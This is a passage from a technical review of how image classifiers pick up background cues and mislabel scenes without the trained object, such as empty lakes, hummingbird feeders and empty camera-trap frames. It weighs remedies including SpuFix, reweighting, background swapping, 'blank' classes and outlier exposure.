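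Raising the correlation to 0.9 added 14.5 points, 14.3 of them as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.7. The standard deviation over four runs was about 12 points at both the lowest and highest correlations. That gives the difference a standard error of about 9 points, so the rise could plausibly be chance.

The rise for the unrelated images was larger and clearer, from an average of 19% to 51%. A picture of a house number has no lake in the background, so the cue can't have made it look like a waterbird. The threshold may be responsible. If networks that rely on the background are less confident about waterbirds on land, the threshold has to drop to accept 95% of the bird pictures, and more images of every kind are then accepted. The hedgehog had the same effect in the ten-picture example. Ming and colleagues did not test this explanation.

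Their experiment with handwritten digits is better evidence that correlation matters. Networks learned to tell 0 from 1 on backgrounds in four colours, and the cue-only images were other digits on the same colours. FPR95 was 5.4% when all the colours were equally common with both digits, and 30.5% when 90% of each digit's pictures had one of its own two colours. The spread over four runs was 1.8 points in the first case and 10.4 in the second, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. However, these images are much simpler than photographs, and a block of colour may be an unusually easy cue to learn.

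*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) repeated all three experiments, with a slightly different hair task. Scores based on the logits again did worse as the correlation rose, but the Waterbirds results varied drastically with the random seed used to generate the composites. Both teams generated a new dataset for each correlation strength, so part of the difference between the results at 0.5 and 0.9 may come from one dataset being harder than the other.

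Later benchmarks include more kinds of animals and settings. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces one of them, Animals MetaCoCo. To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a classifier trained on dogs, foxes and wolves that receives a picture of a cat on grass. The picture contains the grass cue but none of the animals in the training classes. However, a cat also looks somewhat like a fox, so a wrong label wouldn't clearly show that the grass caused the error.

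### Feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for cues that were already in ImageNet's photographs, whereas the cue in Waterbirds was chosen and inserted by researchers. They started with the products of each feature and its weight for a class, which add up to the class's logit. Their ResNet-50 had 2,048 features, so every training picture of a hummingbird gave 2,048 products for the "hummingbird" logit.

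Principal component analysis finds groups of products that rise and fall together across the pictures of a class. Hummingbird pictures with feeders differ from the rest in a similar way, so feeders can end up with a component of their own. The logit can then be written as

logit of class k = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …,

where each α is one component's contribution, measured relative to the average training picture of the class.

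For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most and, for each one, used a program to alter a plain grey image so that the component's contribution increased. They kept the ten components whose altered images got the highest confidence for the class. The method needs a network trained to resist small misleading changes to its input, because the altered images for an ordinary network look like noise.

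A researcher then examined each altered image, the five training images with the largest contribution from that component, and heatmaps of all six. The researcher counted the component as a harmful cue if all of this evidence pointed to something other than the class itself. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 230 classes remained.

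Heatmaps are weak evidence of what a network uses, so Neuhaus and colleagues also looked for images that showed a cue without the class. To find them, they sorted nine million photographs from OpenImages by each cue's contribution. Four networks labelled feeders without hummingbirds "hummingbird", and eucalyptus and other plants without koalas "koala". In ten published examples of each, the confidence was 78% to 94% for the feeders and 36% to 74% for the plants. One of the "koala" pictures showed a grasshopper among the leaves, although ImageNet has a class for grasshoppers.

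OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the experiment used some from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Many of the OpenImages photographs that got the label "hummingbird" showed red flowers. The flowers are weaker evidence of a cue than the feeders, because their red may resemble a hummingbird's throat.

### What the collection can measure

The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. A photograph qualified only if two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the class, and at least two of four networks gave it the class's label.

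Because of this last rule, we can't use the set to estimate how often networks make the mistake. Neuhaus and colleagues could have found 75 mislabelled feeders whether networks mislabel half of all feeders or one in fifty. They also searched among the photographs with the largest contributions from the cue, where mistakes are most likely. The set does show that ordinary photographs can trigger the mistake, and we can use it to compare networks.

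For these comparisons they calculated an AUC (also called AUROC) for each cue. This is the chance that a random real picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random cue-only picture does. The average over the 100 cues was 0.630 for the network that had helped to find them. On average, then, a cue-only picture, such as a feeder without a hummingbird or a plant without a koala, gets the higher probability in about 37% of pairs.

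That network was used to choose the photographs, which may have made its score especially low. But another robust ResNet-50 that was not used to choose them scored only 0.651. Stronger networks trained on the same 1,000 classes scored higher, with ConvNeXt-L at 0.803 and VOLO-D5 at 0.882. Pretraining a ViT-B on the larger ImageNet-21k raised its score from 0.850 to 0.917.

A high AUC doesn't mean the labels are right. If a network gives every feeder a 60% probability of "hummingbird" and every real hummingbird at least 90%, its AUC is a perfect 1, but it still labels every feeder "hummingbird".

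Adding a cue to every picture in a test set avoids the selection problem. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. They put a similar watermark on all of ImageNet's validation pictures, of which only one in 1,000 belongs to the carton class. This raised the average probability that a ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

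The effect was much smaller for newer networks, at 0.8 points for a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet and no more than 0.03 points for three versions of CLIP. The ResNet-50's accuracy also fell by 26.7 points, but the carton cue can't account for all of that, because the watermark covers part of each picture.

### Subtracting a cue from the logit

Once a cue has its own term in the logit, one can remove it without retraining the network. The method that Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix subtracts the contribution of every cue on their list whenever it is positive:

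new logit = old logit − the sum of max(α, 0) over the class's harmful cues.

Suppose a picture of a feeder gets a "hummingbird" logit of 9, with 4 of that coming from the feeder component. The next highest class has a logit of 7. SpuFix lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 5, so the classifier predicts the other class. For a picture of a hummingbird in flight, the logit falls little or not at all, because the feeder component is near zero or negative. This component contributed between 2.9 and 5.9 to the logit in the ten published feeder pictures, and between −1.0 and 2.2 in five random hummingbird pictures from the training set.

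Other networks have different features, so the components do not carry over directly. For each cue, Neuhaus and colleagues found the direction in the new network's weighted features that best followed the original contribution across the class's training pictures. They then subtracted the positive part along that direction.

SpuFix raised the average AUC of the original robust ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763. The gains were much smaller for stronger networks. ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819, and EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, rose from 0.919 to 0.925. These networks had less room to improve, and the matched directions are only approximate.

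The test also favours SpuFix on the original network, because the researchers chose the photographs partly for large values of the contributions that SpuFix subtracts. SpuFix would not correct for a cue that the researchers had missed.

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell slightly for the original network, from 57.4% to 56.8%, and changed by at most 0.1 points for the stronger ones. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of the loss as a good sign. For example, cropping has removed the beam from some test pictures labelled "balance beam", so the network could only have got the label right from the surroundings.

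If all the classes are species, though, SpuFix can only change which species the network names.

### Reweighting the training pictures

Zhang and Ranganath tried to stop the network from learning the cue in the first place. They gave each training picture a weight of

P(label) / P(label | background),

which makes the label and the background independent in the weighted data. Applied to the standard Waterbirds training set, in which 95% of the birds are on the expected background, the formula gives these weights.

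| Training pictures | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

After weighting, 74% of the landbirds and 74% of the waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer helps predict the bird. (Zhang and Ranganath also gave the two classes equal weight in their own Waterbirds experiments.) In the earlier example with one animal feature and one background feature, the best classifier for such data has a logit of 2a instead of 2a + 2b. Its probability of "waterbird" for an empty lake is therefore 50% instead of 95%. The classifier still gives the lake one of the two labels, but now with a low confidence that a detector can act on.

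At r = 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.869 for distinguishing bird pictures from birdless scenes, with standard errors of about 0.016. It also helped with unrelated images when the correlation was strong. At r = 0.9, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.915 to 0.963 with the largest softmax probability as the score. This fits the idea that reliance on the background also makes unrelated images harder to reject, whether or not the threshold is the reason.

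After reweighting, a separate program could still predict the background from the network's features almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.927 instead of 0.935. The network still had the background information but relied on it less for the label. An extra penalty on background information cut the AUROC for predicting the background to 0.745, but it harmed the network's confidence scores, whose AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.698.

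The weights require a background label for every training picture. Waterbirds has these labels, but Zhang and Ranganath also tried using the outer border of each picture instead, with comparable results. The border works when the animal is in the middle of the picture, but camera-trap animals often enter or leave at the edge of the frame, so the border would sometimes contain the animal.

Reweighting also needs training images that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land, so that it can give them more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a related method that concentrates on the group of images with the highest loss, has the same weakness. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that group DRO's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.2% with the full Waterbirds training set and 27.6%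 without the two rare groups.

### Why methods that seek invariance did little

In an appendix, Ming and colleagues test group DRO and four other methods meant to produce a classifier that works equally well in every environment. IRM looks for features for which the same last layer is best in all environments. REx penalises differences in loss between environments. DANN and CDANN train the features so that a second network can't tell which environment a picture came from.

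At r = 0.7, these methods had FPR95s between 70.8% and 73.8% on the scenes without birds, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. The spread over four runs was at least 11.5 points for every method, so even the largest improvement, from group DRO, may be noise. Ming and colleagues interpret these results as support for their theory that a classifier can appear invariant and still use a combination of background features.

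Zhang and Ranganath give a simpler explanation, that the environments were the wrong ones. All the water pictures formed one environment and all the land pictures another. Suppose 70% of the water pictures show waterbirds. Group DRO can give the water pictures more or less weight as a whole, but this doesn't change the 70%, so water remains evidence for the waterbird label. Extra weight can weaken this link only if the groups are combinations of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land.

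Ming and colleagues' appendix describes the groups as such combinations. But Zhang and Ranganath point out that the code library used in the experiments requires every class to be present in every environment, which rules out these combinations.

DANN has a different problem. Removing all information about the background also removes information about the bird when the two nearly always match, because features that reveal the bird then also reveal the background.

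Both objections are convincing, but Zhang and Ranganath compared reweighting with the published results without rerunning group DRO with the right groups. The improvement they achieved does show that training can make birdless scenes easier to reject at this level of correlation.

The correlation may also have been too weak for the methods to make much difference. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) trained networks on data with different strengths of correlation and tested them with the correlation reversed. On handwritten digits with altered shapes, several methods for weakening a cue gave no substantial gain when the correlation was 85% or lower. At 95%, most of them raised AUROC by about 5% to 10%. The gains on chest X-rays were less regular.

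### When a picture has more than one cue

Waterbirds has one deliberate cue, but a photograph of a heron may contain several, such as water, reeds and a grey sky. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study several cues at once. Each picture has a car in the middle, a city or country background, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and the second object each match the car's class 95% of the time.

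The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both cues did not match the car, compared with its accuracy on pictures distributed as in training.

| Training method | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
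| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the accuracy loss from an unusual background shrank, but the loss from an unusual object more than doubled. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. Labels for both reduced all three losses, but accuracy on pictures like those in training fell from about 98% with ordinary training to 91.6%.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble as a remedy. It trains a separate last layer for each type of edited picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds, and another classifier weights these layers for each new picture. The method doesn't require labels for the cues in each picture, but the people using it have to know which cues to edit.

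They describe the network as relying more on one cue after the other has been suppressed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows mathematically that the same pattern can appear even if the network's reliance on the second cue does not grow. In Alavi's simplified model, each cue adds its evidence when it matches the correct label and subtracts it otherwise, and the network's label is right if the total is above zero.

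Suppose the car itself contributes 1 to the classifier's score, the background 1.5 and the object beside the car 1.2. A city car in a city street with a cow beside it scores 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, which is positive, so the label is right. If training removes the background cue, the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the label is wrong. The cow has the same effect as before, but the street no longer offsets it.

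When neither cue matches, removing the background raises the total from −1.7 to −0.2. Alavi proves that in this model the worst case never gets worse as training removes more cues. The group DRO results fit this, since its loss on cars with two mismatched cues fell from 68.5 to 56.5 points even though the loss from the object alone grew.

The same addition can be applied to a scene without an animal, where the animal contributes zero. If water adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "waterbird" and reeds add 1.2, an empty pond with reeds gets a "waterbird" probability of 94%. Removing the reeds cue lowers it to 82%. If the second cue is instead a row of trees that subtracts 1.2, the probability starts at 57%, and removing that cue raises it to 82%. Suppressing a cue could therefore increase the probability of some wrong labels, even if the remaining cue never gets stronger.

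All of the UrbanCars pictures contain a car, so the experiments do not test this prediction. The prediction may not hold, because the cue that the tennis-racket network relied on was rarely enough to produce the label by itself.

### Changing the backgrounds in training

If the training set has no images of waterbirds on land, one can create them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* trains a detector to separate the foreground from the background, using 287 extra images with rough labels for image patches, and then uses the detector's output to put the birds on new backgrounds. An earlier method needed the exact outline of every object.

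Another approach is to make a network's features less sensitive to the background before it learns the task. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) does this with image-and-text models such as CLIP. Its method, BAP, kept accuracy above 90% on the worst combination of bird and background even when every training picture had the expected background. Results were nearly the same when 95% of the training pictures did. This is a large improvement on methods that need some training pictures with unexpected backgrounds, but the figures come from pictures with birds, so they do not measure how often the network would label an empty lake "waterbird".

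A program that replaces the background of a training picture may also damage the bird or change it into another kind, while the picture keeps its old label. Alavi studied what happens if an automatic checker accepts such a picture. In a simulation where the remaining cues always matched the label, one bad edit among 1,000 pictures reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. The network could fit that picture only by ignoring the object and using the cues. Penalising large weights made the network more tolerant of such errors, and adding a few genuine pictures in which the cues did not match the label would do the same.

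Alavi's training procedure therefore includes a manual check of a sample of the edits. The procedure finds types of edit that change the network's logits, discards those with too many errors, and retrains the network on the rest. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels when exact edits were available. With edits made entirely by generative models, it did worse than with exact edits, but still improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks.

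## Class coverage: empty camera-trap frames and classes for everything else

Reweighting, swapped backgrounds and SpuFix all change how strongly a classifier responds to a cue, but a classifier with only animal classes still labels every image as an animal. Whether it can give any other answer depends on its class coverage, meaning how much of what appears in the images it is used on fits one of its trained classes. DeepFaune-UK's 28 classes are all British mammals or birds, so none of them fits an image of an empty wood.

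Fergus ran three systems on the same 2,857 empty frames. DeepFaune-UK gave an animal label to 29.7% of them, the latest version of the French DeepFaune model to 11.3%, and SpeciesNet, Google's worldwide classifier, to 7.4%.

Only 14% of the frames in this test were empty, but the share may be as high as 70% at some camera locations, according to the iWildCam 2021 dataset paper. The last column of the table applies each system's rates to a survey in which 70% of frames are empty.

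| System | Empty frames given an animal label | Animal frames given an animal label | Share of "animal" frames that are really empty, if 70% of all frames are |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK | 29.7% | 99.4% | 41% |
| DeepFaune | 11.3% | 96.5% | 21% |
| SpeciesNet | 7.4% | 98.2% | 15% |

These projections are rough because the empty frames in the test are not typical. They come from MammalWeb sequences that experts had labelled with a species, and Fergus left out the sequences labelled "Nothing". An animal had therefore usually passed the camera shortly before or after each empty frame. Frames triggered by wind might produce more or fewer false labels.

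The comparison probably also favours SpeciesNet, because Fergus built the test set with the same detector that SpeciesNet uses, the older MegaDetector v5a. Fergus ran it over every photograph, provisionally counted a photograph as empty if the detector found nothing, and then corrected the results by hand. Reviewers removed only 774 boxes, so the detector had found nothing at a confidence of 0.2 in at least 2,122 of the 2,896 empty frames in the original set (73%).

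### From a patch of bark to a fallow deer

In one of the empty frames, the detector drew a box around some tree bark and DeepFaune-UK labelled the frame "fallow deer". DeepFaune-UK keeps boxes with a detector confidence of at least 0.25 and labels the whole frame with the class given to the most confident animal box. It treats a frame as empty only if no box of any type is left, so the classifier cannot reject the box around the bark.

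A newer version, 1.3, shows how little a better classifier helps with this. Fergus started from a newer network, trained it on the same crops and kept the detector. The new classifier did better on real animals, mislabelling 126 roe deer images as fallow deer, down from 407. But the same 848 empty frames got an animal label, because the detector passed on the same boxes and every class the classifier could assign was an animal.

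Version 1.3 labelled fewer of the empty frames as sheep or fallow deer, but it labelled 14 of them as red squirrels, up from 4. The test set has only three pictures of red squirrels, and both versions labelled all three as grey squirrels. Every "red squirrel" label from version 1.3 was therefore wrong, and more of these labels were on empty frames (14) than on pictures of grey squirrels (8).

The classifier's training data included no crops of plain bark labelled as not an animal. To make the training crops, the software ran the detector over the training photographs and matched its boxes to boxes that people had drawn around animals. It discarded any detector box without a match. Some of the discarded boxes probably contained unmarked animals, but others would have contained the bark, grass and shadows needed to train an "empty" class.

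The 4,626 validation images that Fergus used to choose alternative thresholds had a similar gap, since none of them was empty. A false box in a picture of a badger could therefore be counted against a low detector threshold, but the images couldn't show how often that threshold would produce false alarms on empty frames.

Some of the 848 labels may be right, since at least five of the 48 frames that Fergus checked at random contained an animal. If the same share holds for the rest, about 88 of the 848 frames contain an animal. Excluding those would lower DeepFaune-UK's error rate only from 29.7% to about 27%. The sample is small, but even if about 22% of the frames contained an animal, the top of the 95% margin of error, the error rate would be about 25%.

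### Why cat, fallow deer and sheep?

Split evenly over 28 classes, the 848 frames would give each class about 30, but cat got 188, fallow deer 99 and sheep 80. Class frequency is a poor explanation for this imbalance, because DeepFaune-UK's training sampled rare classes more often to balance the data. Missed animals are also unlikely to explain the fallow deer and sheep labels, since neither species is among the 14 in the test set.

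The study does not establish whether cues or visual similarity led to these names. Bark in patchy light might look like a fallow deer's spotted coat. Bark might also be a cue if many of the fallow deer in the training pictures stood among trees. The classifier would then have been trained on a lot of bark labelled "fallow deer", because the crops contain a lot of background. After adding the 20% margin, the software expands each crop to a square. About half of the crop's area lies outside the box if the box is square, and about three quarters if it is twice as wide as it is high.

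Indistinct crops may simply tend to get the labels cat and sheep. The first version also labelled 310 images of other animals as cats, and Fergus notes that it tended to label poorly lit or partly visible animals as cats or sheep. Crops with little detail may produce similar features whatever they show, as Lee and Lee suggested for their noise images. Version 1.3, trained on the same crops, labelled only 146 images of other animals as cats, so the label depends on the network as well as the training images.

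A researcher could use the heron test to find out, by comparing false boxes with and without bark, then retraining the classifier on fallow deer photographed away from trees and repeating the comparison.

### Stopping the frame at the detector

The standard way to deal with empty frames is to filter them out before classification. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes an early version that runs one general animal detector on all of an organisation's photographs, then trains a classifier. The same detector worked for a broad range of regions and species. Where it did badly, people could fine-tune it on a small set of local photographs in which they had marked the animals. Dan Morris, the creator of MegaDetector, says people mainly use the program to remove blank images (quoted in *GreenCrossingAI*, 2025).

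Filtering also helps with training data. Many cameras take a burst of pictures, and people often give the whole burst one species label even if the animal appears in only one or two of them. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) ran a detector over pictures from LILA BC, a public collection of camera-trap photographs, and rejected many with species labels as empty, mainly for this reason. Without a filter, a classifier would learn from these cue-only images. For example, it would be trained to label a photograph of an empty waterhole "zebra".

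How well the filter works depends on its threshold. Fergus chose MegaDetector v6 because it found about 97% of the animals in the MammalWeb pictures, compared with about 84% for a smaller detector. A detector that finds faint or half-hidden animals will probably also mistake more bark and shadows for animals. Raising MegaDetector's threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 and setting a minimum confidence of 0.30 for the classifier reduced the number of false positives. The F1 score for empty frames, which also accounts for animal frames wrongly called empty, rose from 0.803 to 0.824. But average recall, the share of each species' pictures that got the right name, fell from 0.866 to 0.813. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 88.8% to 88.9%.

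No later step can recover an animal that the detector missed. DeepFaune-UK gave no animal label to 111 of the pictures with animals, and in 95 of these the detector had found nothing above the threshold. Some of these animals were clearly visible. Single-stage models, which find and name animals in one step, can miss far more. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reports that two such models found no animal in about a quarter of the test images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi.

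Fergus suggests training the detector on hard negatives, meaning empty pictures of the kind it mistakes for animals. This addresses the error in the detector, where it begins. A higher threshold can't separate tree bark from a distant deer if the detector is equally confident about both.

### A class for empty frames

A system can have a "blank" label that comes only from its detector. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a system for African tropical forests, has 64 labels: 61 kinds of animal plus "human", "vehicle" and "blank". It labels a photograph or video "blank" if no detection is left after thresholding. If the detector wrongly draws an animal box around a root, the crop goes on to the species classifier, as in DeepFaune-UK.

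SpeciesNet's classifier has learned "blank" as a class of its own. The system now covers nearly 2,500 categories of animal and draws on 65 million labelled images, according to Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*. The documentation for Google's *SpeciesNet*, written for a slightly earlier release than the one Fergus tested, sets out how the detector and classifier share the decision:

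- If the classifier gives "blank" a high score and the detector has very low confidence in an animal, the answer is "blank".
- If the classifier gives "blank" a score above 0.99, the answer is "blank" whatever the detector found.

Under the second rule, the classifier can override a false box. If it scored the patch of bark at 0.995 for "blank", the frame would count as empty, but at 0.95 the frame could still count as containing an animal. Google explains that missing an animal can be worse than misidentifying one, which is a good reason to set the threshold so high.

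The blank class may not explain SpeciesNet's low error rate of 7.4%, because SpeciesNet also has a different detector from DeepFaune-UK and far more training data, and the test set favours it. DeepFaune also has a lower error rate than DeepFaune-UK, but uses a different detector and confidence threshold. A fairer test would add a blank class to DeepFaune-UK as its 29th class, trained on the false boxes that the software now discards, and change nothing else. Fergus proposes an explicit empty class as future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the 848 frames it would identify as empty.

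Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) already used non-animal categories in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*. Their 55 categories for 630,544 pictures from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique included "ghost" for misfired frames without animals, "setup" for pictures of people installing the cameras, and "fire". In one of their examples, a person had labelled an empty frame "baboon" and the model correctly classified it as empty.

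iNaturalist receives different pictures, because its users normally choose what to photograph. In a thread on its forum, *Use of trail camera images by CV?*, one user says that the site does not reject pictures of habitat. The same user reports seeing many photographs of vegetation that the site's computer vision had identified as anoles, a group of small lizards, although no anole was there. This is one person's impression, and an anole in a bush is easy to miss.

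The user thinks the model has learned which habitats go with which species. If that is right, a missing "empty" class is not the main problem. iNaturalist covers plants as well as animals, so a picture of a bush has some kind of correct answer, even if the model has no class for that particular bush. The model would be choosing the lizard label over a plant label, which looks more like the effect of a habitat cue. An extra class would help only if training also taught the model to score it above the lizard.

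### Backing off to a broader group

SpeciesNet can also give a less specific answer. Suppose a blurred crop gets 35% for fox, 30% for dog, 20% for cat, 5% for all other animals and 10% for blank. No single species has a convincing score, but the three carnivores add up to 85%, so "carnivore" is a sensible answer. In this step, which Google calls rollup, the system moves up from species to genus, family, order and so on until a group has a high enough score. It also moves up when the best species is not on the list for the camera's country. If none of its rules produces an answer, it returns "unknown".

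Backing off to a broader label helps when the image shows a blurred fox, but it does little when the image shows only bark. If all of a classifier's classes are animals, their probabilities always add up to 100% at the level of "animal". Backing off far enough will therefore produce "animal" with complete confidence, however uncertain the classifier is about the species. SpeciesNet avoids this only because "blank" and its other non-animal classes can receive part of the total.

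Backing off to a broader group also loses detail. On the MammalWeb pictures, SpeciesNet returned the label "rabbit and hare family" 2,609 times and "cervidae family" (deer) 2,264 times. It gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, for 59.0% of the images, compared with 88.8% for DeepFaune-UK. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reports that SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of the African images. "Deer" may be enough for someone counting mammals, but not for a land manager in England, where the law sets a close season for roe deer and none for muntjac.

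### A class for anything else

Empty frames are only one kind of picture outside the trained classes. A more ambitious remedy is to add a class for everything else, so that a classifier for cats and dogs would have the classes "cat", "dog" and "anything else". It is difficult to choose the training pictures for that last class.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 with keyboards and porcupines as its ordinary classes and with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". They then tested it on pictures from the remaining 96 classes, all of which belonged in "other". The network did well on bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues measured similarity using a language model's representations of the class names.

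The network only had to separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, and detecting fur is enough to do that. Cups and skyscrapers are a very small sample of "everything else", so a larger and more varied set would presumably work better. But Li and colleagues argue that the examples must share some structure and represent the inputs the model will receive in use, and that this is often unrealistic. They give the example of self-driving cars, where each unfamiliar object may be different from the last.

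Empty camera-trap frames are easier to cover with a single class than most other images without animals, because a camera left in one place for a year may take thousands of them, all showing the same trees. A new site is harder, because its empty frames may look less like the "empty" training images than like the backgrounds in some species' training images.

The choice of empty frames for training matters too. DeepFaune-UK has trouble with empty frames that the detector mistook for animals, and these probably look more like animals than a random view of a wood does. They are like the hamsters in Li and colleagues' experiment. A class trained on random empty frames might catch the frames that the detector already rejects but miss the bark that it mistakes for an animal.

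In the Gorongosa study, Miao and colleagues set aside 14 of their 55 categories and used them to fine-tune the classifier to give unfamiliar pictures low confidence, as measured by an energy score. The fine-tuned system flagged 90.1% of other pictures from those 14 categories, compared with 59.3% for a score based on softmax probability. It flagged 75.7% of pictures from 15 further categories that were not used in the fine-tuning. The drop fits the idea that such training works best on content similar to the examples. But the 15 categories may also have been harder to tell from the known ones, and Miao and colleagues give no softmax figure for them, so we can't say how much of the benefit carried over.

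### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure also trains on pictures from outside the classes, but it adds no new class. Instead, it teaches the network to spread its probability evenly when it sees such a picture. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)].

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and f(x) the network's output for image x. The first term is the usual average penalty over training pictures x with correct labels y. The second is an average over outliers x′, whose target u gives every one of the K classes the same probability, 1/K. The number α sets how much the outliers count. For one outlier, the penalty is

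−(1/K) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K),

which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With 28 classes, the lowest value is log 28, or about 3.3. If a network labels an empty lake "duck" with 93% and splits the rest evenly, the penalty is about 5.7. Training can reduce it by making the network less sure about the duck.

An ordinary classifier still outputs a species label when its probabilities are almost equal, so outlier exposure needs a second step that rejects low-confidence predictions.

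The choice of training outliers should affect what the network learns about cues. In the earlier example with one animal feature a and one background feature b, suppose the "waterbird" logit is w_a a + w_b b and both types of bird are equally common. An empty lake has a = 0 and a positive b, so it gets a probability of 50% only if w_b is zero. If the outliers are empty lakes and fields, the second term of the loss pushes w_b towards zero. The first term pushes it away from zero, because the background raises accuracy on birds from 84% to 92%, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the outliers are pictures with no water or land in them, b is close to zero and the second term hardly affects w_b. The network could then learn to give uncertain predictions for house numbers while still giving confident ones for empty lakes.

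Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a separate collection of photographs as outliers and α set to 0.5. It made most kinds of new content easier to detect, but it did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look nothing like the outlier photographs.

Li and colleagues tested both networks on familiar classes in new conditions, using two other photograph collections and CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog, snow and frost. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these tests, and also reduced it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers attribute this to the network learning to be uncertain about a large range of inputs, including some pictures of familiar things.

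This objection is serious for camera traps, where fog, snow and darkness are normal and a fox in fog should still be labelled a fox. The size of the loss may not carry over, because the experiment used small pictures and only one set of outliers. Empty frames from the same cameras might do less damage, since they differ from the animal pictures mainly in lacking an animal. But they might make the classifier unsure about distant or half-hidden animals, and an "empty" class carries the same risk.

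### Does it help to name the cue?

The narrowest class to add is one for the cue that leads to the wrong label. For example, a classifier that labels feeders "hummingbird" could have a "bird feeder" class.

The two-feature example shows why this might work. Keep the means and variances of 1 and add a third class, "empty lake", whose pictures have the same average water feature as the waterbirds (b = 1) but an average of 0 for the animal feature. If the three classes are equally common, the best classifier uses these logits:

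- waterbird: a + b − 1
- landbird: −a − b − 1
- empty lake: b − 0.5

The "waterbird" score minus the "empty lake" score is a − 0.5. Water is equally typical of both classes, so it cancels out and the difference depends only on the animal feature. With two classes, an empty lake with b = 1.5 got a "waterbird" probability of 95%. It now gets 37% for "waterbird" and 61% for "empty lake".

Adding a class for empty lakes also lowers the scores of real birds. The waterbird score for a typical waterbird on water (a = b = 1) falls from 98% to 62%, because the animal feature in this example is too weak to rule out an empty lake. If the animal feature averaged 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds, the waterbird score would be about 99% for a typical waterbird on water and about 1% for the empty lake. Giving the cue its own class works well if the network has a feature that clearly indicates whether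 an animal is present.

The best real evidence comes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes come from. Neuhaus and colleagues note that it includes classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, which are cues for the standard classes "hummingbird", "koala" and "flagpole". The table gives the mean AUC of two kinds of network on Spurious ImageNet, their set of cue-only photographs.

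| Training | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet only | 0.850 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet-21k, then standard ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| ImageNet-21k only | 0.931 | 0.943 |

Networks in the middle row have no "bird feeder" class because fine-tuning replaced the long list of classes with the standard 1,000. They still kept most of the gain. For ViT-B, the mean AUC rose by 0.081 with ImageNet-21k and fell by only 0.014 after fine-tuning. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on having a "bird feeder" class. One explanation is that learning to name feeders gave the networks features that separate feeders from hummingbirds, and that these features remained after fine-tuning.

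But ImageNet-21k also contains many more photographs, and more data of any kind might have had the same effect. Some of the results suggest this. A ViT-L version of CLIP, pretrained on two billion captioned web images from LAION-2B, scored 0.912 after training on ImageNet, close to ViT-B's 0.917. However, it is a larger network, and its training captions may well have named many of the cues, such as the word "feeder" in the caption of a feeder photograph. Its score therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding data without names for the cues.

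Giving a confounding object its own class does not always seem to be enough. ImageNet-21k has a class for flags, yet Neuhaus and colleagues report that the US flag still strongly affected the "flagpole" class, even in networks trained on ImageNet-21k. This pair may be unusually difficult, because flags and flagpoles appear together so often that both labels usually fit a picture of either one.

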